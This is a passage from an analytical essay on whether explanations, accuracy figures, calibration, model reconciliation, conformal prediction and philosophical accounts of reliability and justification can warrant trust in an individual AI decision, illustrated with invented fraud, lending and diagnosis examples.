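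Reported trust is an even weaker guide to whether an explanation is informative. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and others in which people reported similar levels of trust whether they received real explanations or empty ones that gave no insight into the recommendation.

Freiesleben and König separate the question of what counts as an explanation from the question of which explanations are good for a particular person. Experiments with people can answer the second question, but the first needs conceptual and mathematical work. Checking whether a particular explanation is faithful requires tests of the model. A developer who wants doctors to rely on heat maps as accounts of the model needs both experiments with doctors and tests of the model, because neither usefulness nor faithfulness guarantees the other.

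Baer and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary separately whether the AI is right and whether the explanation describes the AI correctly. It would show how often people notice bad reasoning when an accurate explanation reveals it, and whether an explanation that fits the task but misdescribes the AI helps or harms their decisions.

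## What performance figures say about a single decision

A doctor who cannot tell from a heat map whether to accept an AI system's flag may ask instead how often the system is right. Performance figures compare a system's outputs with what turned out to be true. Unlike explanations, they are direct evidence of whether decisions are correct, but they don't show what an output depended on or whether those factors were relevant. They also describe a group of past cases, while the doctor has to decide about one patient. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify believing an output, but even if it is, the record has to apply to the case being decided.

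### Accuracy and false alarms

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud detector on 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1 percent) are fraudsters. The detector has a sensitivity of 95 percent, meaning that it flags 95 percent of fraudsters. Its specificity is also 95 percent, meaning that it clears 95 percent of honest people. (The figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 95 | 5 | 100 |
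| Honest people | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector's accuracy, the share of all its outputs that are right, is also 95 percent. But only 95 of the 590 people it flags are fraudsters, which gives it a positive predictive value of 16 percent. An official who thinks a flagged person is 95 percent likely to be a fraudster has confused the positive predictive value with the share of fraudsters who get flagged.

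The positive predictive value depends on how common fraud is. If 2,000 of the 10,000 people were fraudsters, the same detector would flag 1,900 of them and 400 honest people, and 83 percent of its flags would be right. Accuracy can be an especially poor guide when fraud is rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 were fraudsters, a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate.

### Groups within the average

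Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 people have short records, and the detector is right about only 60 percent of them. It can still be right about 95 percent of people overall. If this group contains five fraudsters, all of whom it flags, the results could be:

| | People | Accuracy | Flagged | Guilty among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short records | 500 | 60% | 205 | 5 (2%) |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 97% | 385 | 90 (23%) |
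| Total | 10,000 | 95% | 590 | 95 (16%) |

A flagged person with a short record is almost certainly honest, but nobody could know this from the overall figures. The agency can test the detector separately on people with short records. But if it also divides them by age, region and type of benefit, the groups will soon contain too few cases. Even in the group of 500, the sensitivity is calculated from five fraudsters, and missing one would lower it from 100 to 80 percent.

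### Changed conditions

Performance figures also depend on the conditions of the test. If a crackdown reduces the number of fraudsters from 100 to 20, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity will flag 19 fraudsters and 499 honest people, and fewer than 4 percent of its flags will be right. Sensitivity can change as well. If there are still 100 fraudsters but they learn to avoid the patterns it detects, it might catch only 60 of them, and 11 percent of its flags would be right. The COVID-19 models that lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain show how large such a drop can be.

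Refused applicants have no loan to repay, so our lender cannot easily check whether its figures are still accurate for people who score 0.90. It would have to use records from before it adopted the threshold, or lend to some high-risk applicants as a test.

### Calibration

Unlike an accuracy figure, a score of 0.90 appears to describe the individual applicant. Such scores are usually tested for calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives a probability of *p*, a share *p* turn out positive. If the model is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 applicants who score 0.90 will default.

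Calibration is also a property of groups. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration lets you predict how many events will occur but not which ones. If a fifth of all applicants default, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.20 is perfectly calibrated, although it cannot distinguish a good borrower from a bad one. A calibrated model may also predict the wrong thing, as the health-care algorithm did when it predicted cost instead of need.

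Höltgen shows that calibration is useful to someone who cares equally about each event. A lender that makes many loans of the same size is in roughly that position, but an applicant cares about only one of those loans. If the lender knows how many borrowers will default, it can work out its losses and set its interest rates without knowing which ones.

### One person in many groups

In 1866 the logician John Venn observed that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes. A patient may be a woman, a smoker and a 60-year-old, and each of these groups may have a different rate of disease. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these rates the reference class problem. Höltgen gives the example of the actor Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer. The figure was presumably the rate among women with a particular genetic mutation, and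 doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her a different figure.

Defining the group by everything known about a person doesn't solve the problem, because she may have no exact match in the data. A broader group contains more people but ignores some of what makes her different.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses this problem to criticise a common view about fairness. According to that view, if scores are calibrated within each racial group, a given score means the same thing for everyone who receives it, whatever their race. Hu imagines a model that gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups, defined by race, age and sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. The share of people with that score who have the predicted outcome depends on how we classify her:

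| Emily as | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White | 80% |
| 20 years old | 80% |
| A woman | 67.5% |
| A 20-year-old white woman | 70% |

The model is calibrated by race and by age, since a score of 8 corresponds to 80 percent for both races and both age groups. It is not calibrated by sex. Calibration by race would determine what Emily's score means only if race were the right way to classify her, and the common view includes no argument for that.

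Developers can require a model to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once, which is called multicalibration. Hu accepts that this may improve predictions but denies that it determines what each person's score means. Only a perfect model can be calibrated within every group, because the people an imperfect model gets wrong form a group in which it is miscalibrated.

One could use the narrowest group with enough people in it, which would give Emily 70 percent. This seems sensible if the decision-maker knows only her race, age and sex, but the figure could change again if they learned that she had a disability, one of Hu's examples of further relevant information. On Hu's argument, then, calibration is a useful check on a model but doesn't guarantee what Emily's score means.

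### Equally good models that disagree

Two equally accurate models can produce different decisions for the same person because they sort people into different groups. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) illustrates it with six patients, three of whom will have some medical event. A method puts three patients in a high-risk group, where two have the event, and three in a low-risk group, where one does. The nine possible groupings are equally well calibrated and separate high risk from low equally well, but no patient is in the same group in all nine.

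Stern also reports a 1995 study by Lemeshow and colleagues, who used two models to predict deaths among 11,320 intensive-care patients. The models had similar calibration and a similar ability to separate patients who died from those who survived. Their predictions differed by only 1 percentage point on average, because the differences mostly cancelled out, but for 19.8 percent of patients they differed by more than 20 points. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors but had only three in common. Stern concludes that such disagreement weakens the case for using the scores in an individual's treatment, but not the economic case for using them to allocate resources across many patients.

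Models can disagree even when they use the same information. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four kinds of neural network on each of five sets of medical images. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. By the study's main statistical test, all but two of the 1,000 networks were as accurate as the best of their kind. Yet the share of images on which at least one copy gave a different diagnosis ranged from 1.2 percent, for one kind of network on blood cells, to 50 percent, for another on breast ultrasounds. For those images, the diagnosis a patient receives can depend on the random starting values.

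The 50 percent figure overstates how often two copies would disagree, because it counts an image even if only one copy out of 50 differs from the rest. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a rule that, for well-calibrated groups of networks, two copies disagree about as often as a single copy is wrong. The ultrasound networks were wrong about 12 percent of the time, so two of them should disagree on roughly 12 percent of images.

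Networks can also count as "equally accurate" because there were too few test images to show a difference. The ultrasound test set had only 156 images. A more sensitive test, which compares networks image by image, found more differences. For one kind of network on abdominal scans, only 12 percent of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one. But there was always at least one such copy, so choosing the network with the best test results would not have removed the arbitrariness.

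If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would grant, the lender cannot defend the refusal by citing its model's accuracy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) cites researchers who call this problem a "crisis of justifiability". Whether a court should overturn the refusal is a separate, legal question.

### Reconciling two models

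Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that making predictions about many people reduces the problem. Data may never show which of two models is right about one person. But if the models disagree about a thousand people, those people form a reference class, and their outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong about them on average.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turned this idea into a procedure. Suppose a consumer group disputes the lender's model and builds its own. In slightly simplified form, the two sides would do the following:

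1. Collect records of people whose outcomes are known and whom neither side used in training, say 10,000 borrowers.
2. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance, say 0.20. If they make up less than a chosen share of the sample, say 5 percent, stop.
3. Split these people into those who get a higher score from the lender's model and those who get a higher score from the consumer group's. Suppose 1,000 people score higher on the lender's model, with an average of 0.75 against 0.45 on the consumer group's.
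4. Compare each model's average with the actual default rate in each group. If 480 of the 1,000 defaulted, the lender's model is too high by 0.27 and the consumer group's is too low by 0.03.
5. Correct the most serious error, taking into account both the size of the group and the size of the gap. Here, subtract 0.27 from the lender's score for all 1,000 people.
6. Go back to step 2 with the corrected model.

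In step 4, at least one model's average must be off by more than 0.10, because the two averages differ by more than 0.20. Each correction reduces a model's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its predictions and the outcomes. The reduction equals the group's share of the sample times the square of the gap between the model's average and the actual rate, here 0.10 × 0.27², or about 0.007. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process must stop, and it can stop only when the models disagree about few people.

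Roth and colleagues conclude that two models cannot be equally accurate, impossible to improve, and in substantial disagreement all at once. Multiplicity still appears in practice because developers choose from a restricted class of models, such as networks of one design, and a corrected model can fall outside that class. The result is consistent with the ultrasound findings because nobody had reconciled those networks. Roth and Tolbert estimate that reconciling two fairly good models, so that they agree within 0.05 for 95 percent of people, would take about 34,000 records. A large lender may have that many, but a hospital with a few hundred ultrasounds does not.

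The procedure works much faster than the theory requires. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. It always finished within seven rounds and nearly always left no substantial disagreements. However, they counted two scores as disagreeing only if they differed by more than 0.20. Scores of 0.60 and 0.79 would therefore count as agreeing, although our lender would accept an applicant at one score and refuse at the other. Behzad and colleagues cite an extension by Du and others that also makes the models agree on the decision.

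### What agreement leaves open for one person

Suppose our applicant is in the group of 1,000, with a score of 0.90 from the lender's model and 0.62 from the consumer group's. After the correction, the lender's model gives her 0.63, so the two models agree and both would accept her. But the correction came from an average. Perhaps 100 of the 1,000 share her low income and recent default, and 90 of them defaulted, compared with about 43 percent of the other 900. The correction has then made the model more accurate overall but less accurate for people like her, and the two models now agree on a figure that is far too low for her.

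Someone who noticed this could challenge the model again. Roth and colleagues describe a version of this process in which anyone can name a group, and the model must change if the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong. Such challenges can correct the score for people with her income and credit record, but not for her alone, because the data contain at most one outcome for her.

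Roth and colleagues state that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. They compare a world where every day has a 50 percent chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. Nobody could use weather records to tell these worlds apart, though in the second world every day's true probability of rain is 0 or 1.

They also consider Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people about whom two models still disagree after reconciliation, and who takes little comfort from the models' agreement about everyone else. They answer that such people are rare enough for an institution to treat them differently, by sending their cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours them. This is a good policy, but it doesn't help people about whom both models make the same wrong prediction.

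With more than two models, the result can depend on the order in which the developer reconciles them. In one of Behzad and colleagues' tests on income data, two orders gave final errors of 0.155 and 0.146. An applicant near the threshold could be refused under one order and accepted under another, so the decision may still be partly arbitrary.

Reconciliation also cannot find an error that all the models share, because it examines only cases where they disagree. Haghighat and colleagues therefore add a step that compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar cases. Another step treats a training record as an error and reverses its outcome if the models on average strongly predict the opposite. This may correct real mistakes, but it could also record a default for someone who repaid a loan despite a strong prediction that they would not.

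### Confidence scores and abstention

Some systems report how reliable each answer is, most simply with a confidence score, which is usually the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. A doctor might reasonably give more weight to a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.98 than to one with 0.55. But the score is useful only if the model is calibrated, and calibration is again an average over everyone with the same score. A model that relies on a shortcut can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, as when the code on an old application form raises a good borrower's estimated risk to 0.90.

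A system can also abstain when a case seems too uncertain. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this with groups of two, five and ten networks that gave a diagnosis only when they all agreed. The diagnoses they gave were generally more accurate and more stable than those of a single network, but more patients got no diagnosis and would need a doctor's review.

In an invented example, a single network is right about 900 of 1,000 scans. Five networks all agree on 800 of the scans and are right about 770 of those, or 96 percent. A doctor reviews the other 200. She has better grounds for trusting an answer the networks agree on, but 30 patients still have a wrong diagnosis, and nothing marks their scans as doubtful. In the real study, the networks consistently misclassified some chest X-rays in this way. Lockfisch and colleagues warn against treating agreement as proof of correctness.

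### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the 1990s, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the truth, say 90 percent of the time. This percentage is called the coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version for numerical outcomes. Adapted to diagnosis, it works like this:

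1. Train a model, then run it on 99 new patients whose diagnoses are known.
2. For each patient, subtract the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A high result means a bad miss.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For the next patient, list every diagnosis whose result would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

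If the model gives the next patient 0.62 for pneumonia, 0.28 for heart failure and 0.10 for chronic lung disease, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her result is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains her true diagnosis. This holds for any model, even a bad one. The exact assumption is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*). This assumption can fail if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to receive different patients, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

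The guarantee is also an average over patients. Coverage of 90 percent can mean 95 percent for nine tenths of patients and 45 percent for the rest, because 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90. Barber and colleagues note that a 95 percent guarantee can hold even if coverage is 0 percent for everyone under 25. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) adds that the method can cover common harmless moles too often and melanoma too rarely, when a clinic needs melanoma covered more reliably than harmless moles.

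Recent medical studies have found such gaps. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) tested prediction sets for Parkinson's disease and related conditions that were meant to contain the right label 90 percent of the time. For healthy controls, they did so 90.65 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time in the group of records with the most missing information. That group had 40 percent of the healthy controls' records and 94 of the 115 misses. Another version of the method included the right label for every healthy control in the group, but for 97 percent of the group's records it listed all three possible labels, so those sets could not help a doctor choose among them.

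Improving coverage for one group often has drawbacks. Using hospital data, *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that methods which adapt to similar patients sometimes improved coverage for subgroups, but often produced much larger prediction sets and less stable results. A hospital can instead set a separate cut-off for each group. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested this on predictions about Alzheimer's disease and found that coverage dropped when a group had few patients for setting the cut-off, falling to about 60 percent when it had only one patient. With a single cut-off for everyone, coverage was too low for groups in which large prediction errors were more common.

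### Guarantees for each person

A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like her. Barber and colleagues restate a result, proved by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the population. Suppose a method predicts a range for how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the range is guaranteed to contain the true value 95 percent of the time for every possible combination of features. If the features vary continuously, the ranges must be infinitely wide on average. Nobody in the data has exactly her features, so the data alone cannot rule out that people exactly like her respond quite differently from everyone else.

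A weaker promise would be 95 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. The hospital could keep it by requiring 99.5 percent coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one group of that size, the ranges would miss only 5 percent of its members. But the ranges would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. The hospital can give more useful guarantees for large groups that it chooses in advance, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Each patient then has a guarantee for the chosen groups they belong to, but may also belong to a group that the hospital didn't think to include.

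Prediction sets are even less helpful for a loan, which has only two outcomes. If applicants like ours have a true default risk of 0.60, a set containing only "default" is right 60 percent of the time, so 90 percent coverage for them usually requires listing both outcomes. The lender needs the risk itself, but *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that, without assumptions about the population, any range meant to contain one person's true risk has a minimum width that more computing power or a better algorithm cannot remove.

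Guarantees for each person become possible with assumptions about the data. Tibshirani and colleagues give the textbook example of linear regression, where the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus random errors that follow a bell curve of constant width. If that is true, the standard 95 percent range contains the outcome 95 percent of the time for every combination of features. But the doctor then needs reason to believe that her patient's outcome follows the same formula, and a good average record on other patients cannot fully establish that.

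## Philosophical arguments over what makes trust justified

A doctor may know that a system has an excellent record on patients like hers and still wonder whether she is justified in believing its verdict on a particular scan. Philosophers disagree about what more she needs, if anything. Some think the system only needs to be reliable, meaning that its decisions tend to be correct in the conditions where the hospital uses it. Others think she needs good reasons for the decision, even if the system reached it in some other way. Still others think she needs to know what the output actually depended on, so that she can compare this with the criteria that should count.

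### Reliability without transparency

Nobody can check a large computation step by step, but Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that reliability can still justify scientists in believing the results of computer simulations. They build on process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In their version, computational reliabilism, the evidence of reliability comes from outside the computation. For example, the simulation may have passed tests, similar methods may have worked before, or competent experts may have built it.

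Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. Someone is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that would give true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record is evidence of reliability but is not the same thing. Durán sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

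- technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates and validation on new data
- scientific practice, such as whether the algorithm's categories fit accepted theory and whether experts chose suitable data and settings
- social assessment, such as debate, replication and testing by other researchers

Indicators can also count against a system. The software of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients radiation overdoses. Its developers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

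Durán's main example shows why accuracy is only one indicator of reliability. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.954, which Durán describes as being right about 95 percent of the time, although AUC measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted theory connects it to the curve of a person's mouth.

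This verdict seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition. A network that classified new faces correctly 95 percent of the time would give true outputs most of the time, whatever its basis. Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more diverse set of faces. If that is the only problem, the missing theory is just a warning of future errors, and justification still requires only reliability. But if the network's outputs would remain unjustified even with perfect results on new faces, justification requires more than reliability. Durán does not clearly choose between these readings, and does not fully explain how people should weigh conflicting indicators.

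A system can also be reliable in some places but not others. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies the theory to people working with AI. If doctors using a system have repeatedly done better than either the doctors or the system alone, that record is evidence that the combination is a reliable process. But the paper's claims about reliability concern the process, not any single use of it, so a doctor who disagrees with the system cannot tell from the record which of them is right this time.

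### Right answers by luck

A reliable model can still be right by luck. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, imagines a reliable version of the COVID-19 models that based their diagnoses partly on the space above patients' shoulders. On the reliabilist view, a doctor who accepts its diagnosis has a justified belief, and the belief is usually true. But it may be true only because of how the patient happened to stand. Vandenburgh concludes that the doctor does not know that the patient has COVID-19, and argues that she needs knowledge to act on the output without further inquiry.

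Statistics about a group raise a related problem. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million has overwhelming grounds for believing it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. In Vandenburgh's legal example, a bus has caused a crash and one company runs 80 percent of the city's buses. Blaming that company would usually be right, but the statistic seems too weak for a court to hold it liable. The figure would be the same if another company's bus had caused the crash, whereas an eyewitness would probably have described a different bus.

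How far this applies to AI depends on the task. A tumour changes the scan, so a model that responds to the tumour resembles the eyewitness, while one that responds to which hospital made the scan is more like the bus statistic. Loan decisions fall in between. Our applicant's low income and recent default are facts about her that bear on her ability to repay, but they would be on file whether or not she went on to repay. If evidence of this kind could never justify a decision, no lender, human or automated, could justify any refusal. That seems too strict, since a lender has to predict the future, while a court can look for better evidence about a past crash.

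### The robustness requirement

To rule out luck, Vandenburgh requires robustness, using a condition philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the person would still hold it. Someone who reads the time from a clock that stopped at 8:14 has an unsafe belief even at 8:14, because a minute later they would still believe it was 8:14. For a model, the relevant situations are similar ones in which it gives the same output. An auditor can test a model's safety in this sense by combining an image of healthy lungs with the background of a COVID-positive X-ray. If the model still reports COVID-19, its correct diagnoses may not be safe.

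A model can meet this requirement while using an irrelevant feature. In Vandenburgh's example, a model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and it also receives an unrelated feature *y*, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

and answers 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3, depending on *y*. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0. An explanation could reasonably list *y* as a factor, but the answer is always right. A suspicious explanation is therefore a reason to run further tests, and does not prove that the output could easily have been wrong.

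Safety also depends on where people use the model. Suppose it mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Its COVID-19 diagnoses can be safe in a hospital where SARS is rare, but where SARS is common they are unsafe even for patients who do have COVID-19, because any of those patients could easily have had SARS instead. By the same reasoning, a model that attackers could fool with altered images is acceptable in a hospital where such attacks are unlikely.

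Deciding which situations count as similar takes judgement. Moving a patient a few centimetres is a small change in the world, but it can alter most of the pixels in an X-ray. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the two images would be identical although the situations were very different. Developers therefore cannot judge similarity simply by measuring the distance between two data files.

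The requirement is also too demanding for predictions. Even if our applicant's true risk of default is 0.90, she could easily repay, so the belief that she will default is not safe. The lender can at most have a safe belief about the risk itself, meaning that its estimate would still have been accurate if, say, she had used a newer form, and it is reasonable to ask that of a lender.

Reliabilists can accept much of this, since Durán and Formanek already count robustness as evidence of reliability. The remaining disagreement is about shortcuts that keep working. Vandenburgh mentions a model that distinguishes gulls from warblers by the water in the background. This model could be very reliable if gulls nearly always appear near water, and someone counting birds would lose little by using it. A hospital has more reason to worry about a shortcut, because it seldom knows in advance that the shortcut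 will keep working.

### Good reasons, whatever produced the decision

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model if it is reliable and "justifiable", meaning that someone can give good normative reasons for its decisions. They do not ask what actually produced the output. Their main analogy is to American appeals courts, where a judge checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the written reasons are sound. The appeals judge does not try to discover what motivated the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor with a bias towards the police.

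Babic and colleagues make an exception for evidence of a bribe, which would presumably matter even if the written opinion contained no mistakes. One reason is that appeals courts usually accept the trial court's findings of fact, such as whether a witness was credible, so they depend on the trial judge having assessed the facts honestly. A doctor can depend on a diagnostic model in much the same way. She can check the argument that a patient with this tumour needs an operation, but if only the model has detected the tumour, she also needs to know whether its finding is sound.

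Babic and colleagues' other analogy is paracetamol, which doctors have trusted for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. They attribute this trust to clinical trials and to the institutions that oversee medicines. This is a good argument against requiring an explanation of the mechanism, but it supports basing trust on reliability at least as much as on giving reasons, since trials measure how well a drug works. Paracetamol is also easier to check than many AI decisions, since a patient soon finds out whether her headache has gone.

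Their example of a queue of 100 people for kidney transplants shows the role of reasons more clearly. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. To justify this, the organisers would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years he might gain with those of other patients. They might also rule out race as a consideration, whatever the consequences. Now suppose that the first 50 patients are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the other 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health. It is hard to see what could justify Tom's place, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require opening the black box. The organisers could say that they had drawn lots, but that seems a wrong way to distribute scarce organs in ordinary circumstances.

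Babic and colleagues want people to write these justifications and doubt that software could. A program can find out what most people approve of, but the majority can be wrong, as many people were when they approved of slavery.

### A system that argues for its decisions

Some defenders of justifiability imagine automating the justification of decisions. A black box would make recommendations, and a second program, trained on relevant subjects including moral philosophy, would produce an argument for each one. The argument need not reflect how the black box reached its recommendation.

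In their example, a doctor called Susan favours chemotherapy for Dave, who has late-stage cancer, while the system recommends palliative care. Susan knows that the system is more reliable than she is, but she rechecks her reasoning and finds no mistake. She has overlooked that Dave comes from a culture centred on food. Chemotherapy would stop him enjoying it, and he sees little point in living longer without that pleasure. When the second program points this out, she understands why palliative care suits him better. From the system's record alone, she could have inferred that she had probably missed something, but not what it was.

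Reliabilists can object that a system's arguments for its answers are superfluous. Suppose system A is right 99 percent of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80 percent of the time and argues for its answers. When they disagree, the obvious policy is to follow A. Defenders of justifiability answer that B's argument might show that the disagreement is one of the rare cases where A is wrong. If the argument contains conclusive evidence, A's record no longer matters.

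Some invented figures show how much this answer depends on the reader's judgment. Suppose both systems answer yes or no in 1,000 cases and make their mistakes independently. They are both right in 792 cases and both wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 206, where A is right in 198 and B in 8. A person reads B's argument in each of these cases and follows B whenever the argument persuades her.

| Reader | Times she rightly switches to B | Times she wrongly switches to B | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
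|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows A | 0 | 0 | 990 |
| Accepts 90% of the arguments for right answers and 30% of those for wrong ones | 7 | 59 | 938 |
| Accepts 90% of the arguments for right answers and 2% of those for wrong ones | 7 | 4 | 993 |

If she accepts 90 percent of the arguments for right answers, reading the arguments helps her only if she accepts fewer than about 4 percent of those for wrong answers. She might manage this when an argument points to something she can look up, such as a default recorded under the wrong person's name. She is much less likely to manage it when the argument weighs familiar considerations against one another, and in that case she does better to follow A, as the reliabilists advise.

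### Plausible arguments for wrong decisions

The second program produces an argument whether or not the recommendation is right, so its arguments could lead people to accept wrong recommendations. Its defenders accept this risk and say that the black box should also be as reliable as possible. They argue that any justification of a wrong decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, which an expert might notice. They add that people find errors more easily in other people's arguments than in their own.

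But an argument can contain only true statements and still leave out the one fact that would defeat it. The defenders count this as a mistake, but a reader will not notice it unless she already knows the missing fact. An argument can also give a consideration whatever weight is needed to support the decision. In the pair of loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues' audit, the model's stated reasons used the same debt ratio to justify refusing one and approving the other. Either argument might have seemed acceptable by itself.

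The defenders discuss a similar problem. A bank refuses Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, and the second program cites a minimum score of 720. The bank typically refuses white applicants in his position only if they score 660 or less. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. The defenders answer that regular audits of the justifications would expose the inconsistency, and that reading the model would not, because even a fair estimate of repayment may use features that correlate with race. Audits probably would expose it, but an auditor could also find it by comparing the bank's decisions, without the written justifications. Sam sees only his own letter, so he could not detect the inconsistency.

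In another of their examples, the justifications give a minimum score of 700 for everyone, but the model uses 710 for Indian applicants. No Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. The defenders consider the bank's procedure fair because the banker has decided every case by the same standard. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 applied, they expect the banker would notice that a refusal would break the stated rule. The procedure's fairness then depends on the banker checking each recommendation, and some bankers will simply accept them.

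### What actually drove the output

In *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, Baum and colleagues also propose a second program, but theirs would report the considerations behind the output. A professional could compare these with the reasons that ought to count, and accept or reject the recommendation accordingly. Schmidt and colleagues (2025) add that a doctor who does not know how a system reached its output may lack knowledge even if her belief is true and justified, because the belief may not be safe, meaning that it could easily have been false.

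In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli says an explanation should be short enough to understand and should let people predict, much better than chance, what the system will do with other inputs. It does not have to match the computation. Zerilli compares this with a council that bans tall buildings. To judge the ban, people need to know the two or three considerations that mattered most to the majority, and scans of the councillors' brains would not help them. Since people accept such explanations from human officials, Zerilli argues, they should normally accept them from machines that do the same job.

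The approach works well for a classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. An explanation that mentions only the snow omits almost all of the network's calculations, but it lets people predict errors, and anyone who knows about wolves can see that snow is a bad reason for the label.

But common methods often fall short of Zerilli's standard. In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effect of small changes about as well as guessing. Even successful prediction may not be enough. Rudin worried that an explanation might cite race when the model used only age and criminal history. Zerilli thinks such an explanation would be somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. A defendant would need to know which factors the model actually used, because objecting to the use of race is different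 from objecting to the use of criminal history.

### The problem of proxies

Defenders of justifiability reply more generally that models mostly rely on proxies, and that naming a proxy does not show what it stands for. In the cancer example, the recommendation depended partly on Dave's ethnic group, which correlated with his preferences. If Susan had learned only that his ethnic group affected the recommendation, she might have rejected it even though it was right for him. Similarly, a full account of how the health-care algorithm predicted costs would not show whether cost was a good guide to need. Zerilli concedes that some correlations are so puzzling that even a rich explanation leaves people unable to say whether they are good reasons.

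The reply is correct that an account of the model cannot establish that a feature is a relevant criterion. But the explanation would be more useful to Susan than the reply suggests. If Dave came from the same community but had never cared about food, the system might well make the same recommendation, and the second program might produce the same argument. If Susan learned that the output depended on his ethnic group, she would see that the system may have used it as a substitute for his own wishes, and that she should ask him about them. If he confirmed that food mattered to him, she would have a better justification than either program could give her.

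### The charge of rationalisation

Babic and colleagues object that post-hoc methods such as LIME only provide a rationalisation of a decision after the fact and do not reveal what led to it.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements, and people rely on those explanations anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's outputs would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining explanations with information about how the developers designed the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail.

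The comparison with human experts has limited value, because a patient who doubts a doctor's explanation can ask further questions, and the doctor is accountable for the advice. The evidence about prediction is a stronger defence, but it supports only methods that help people predict what the model in question will do.

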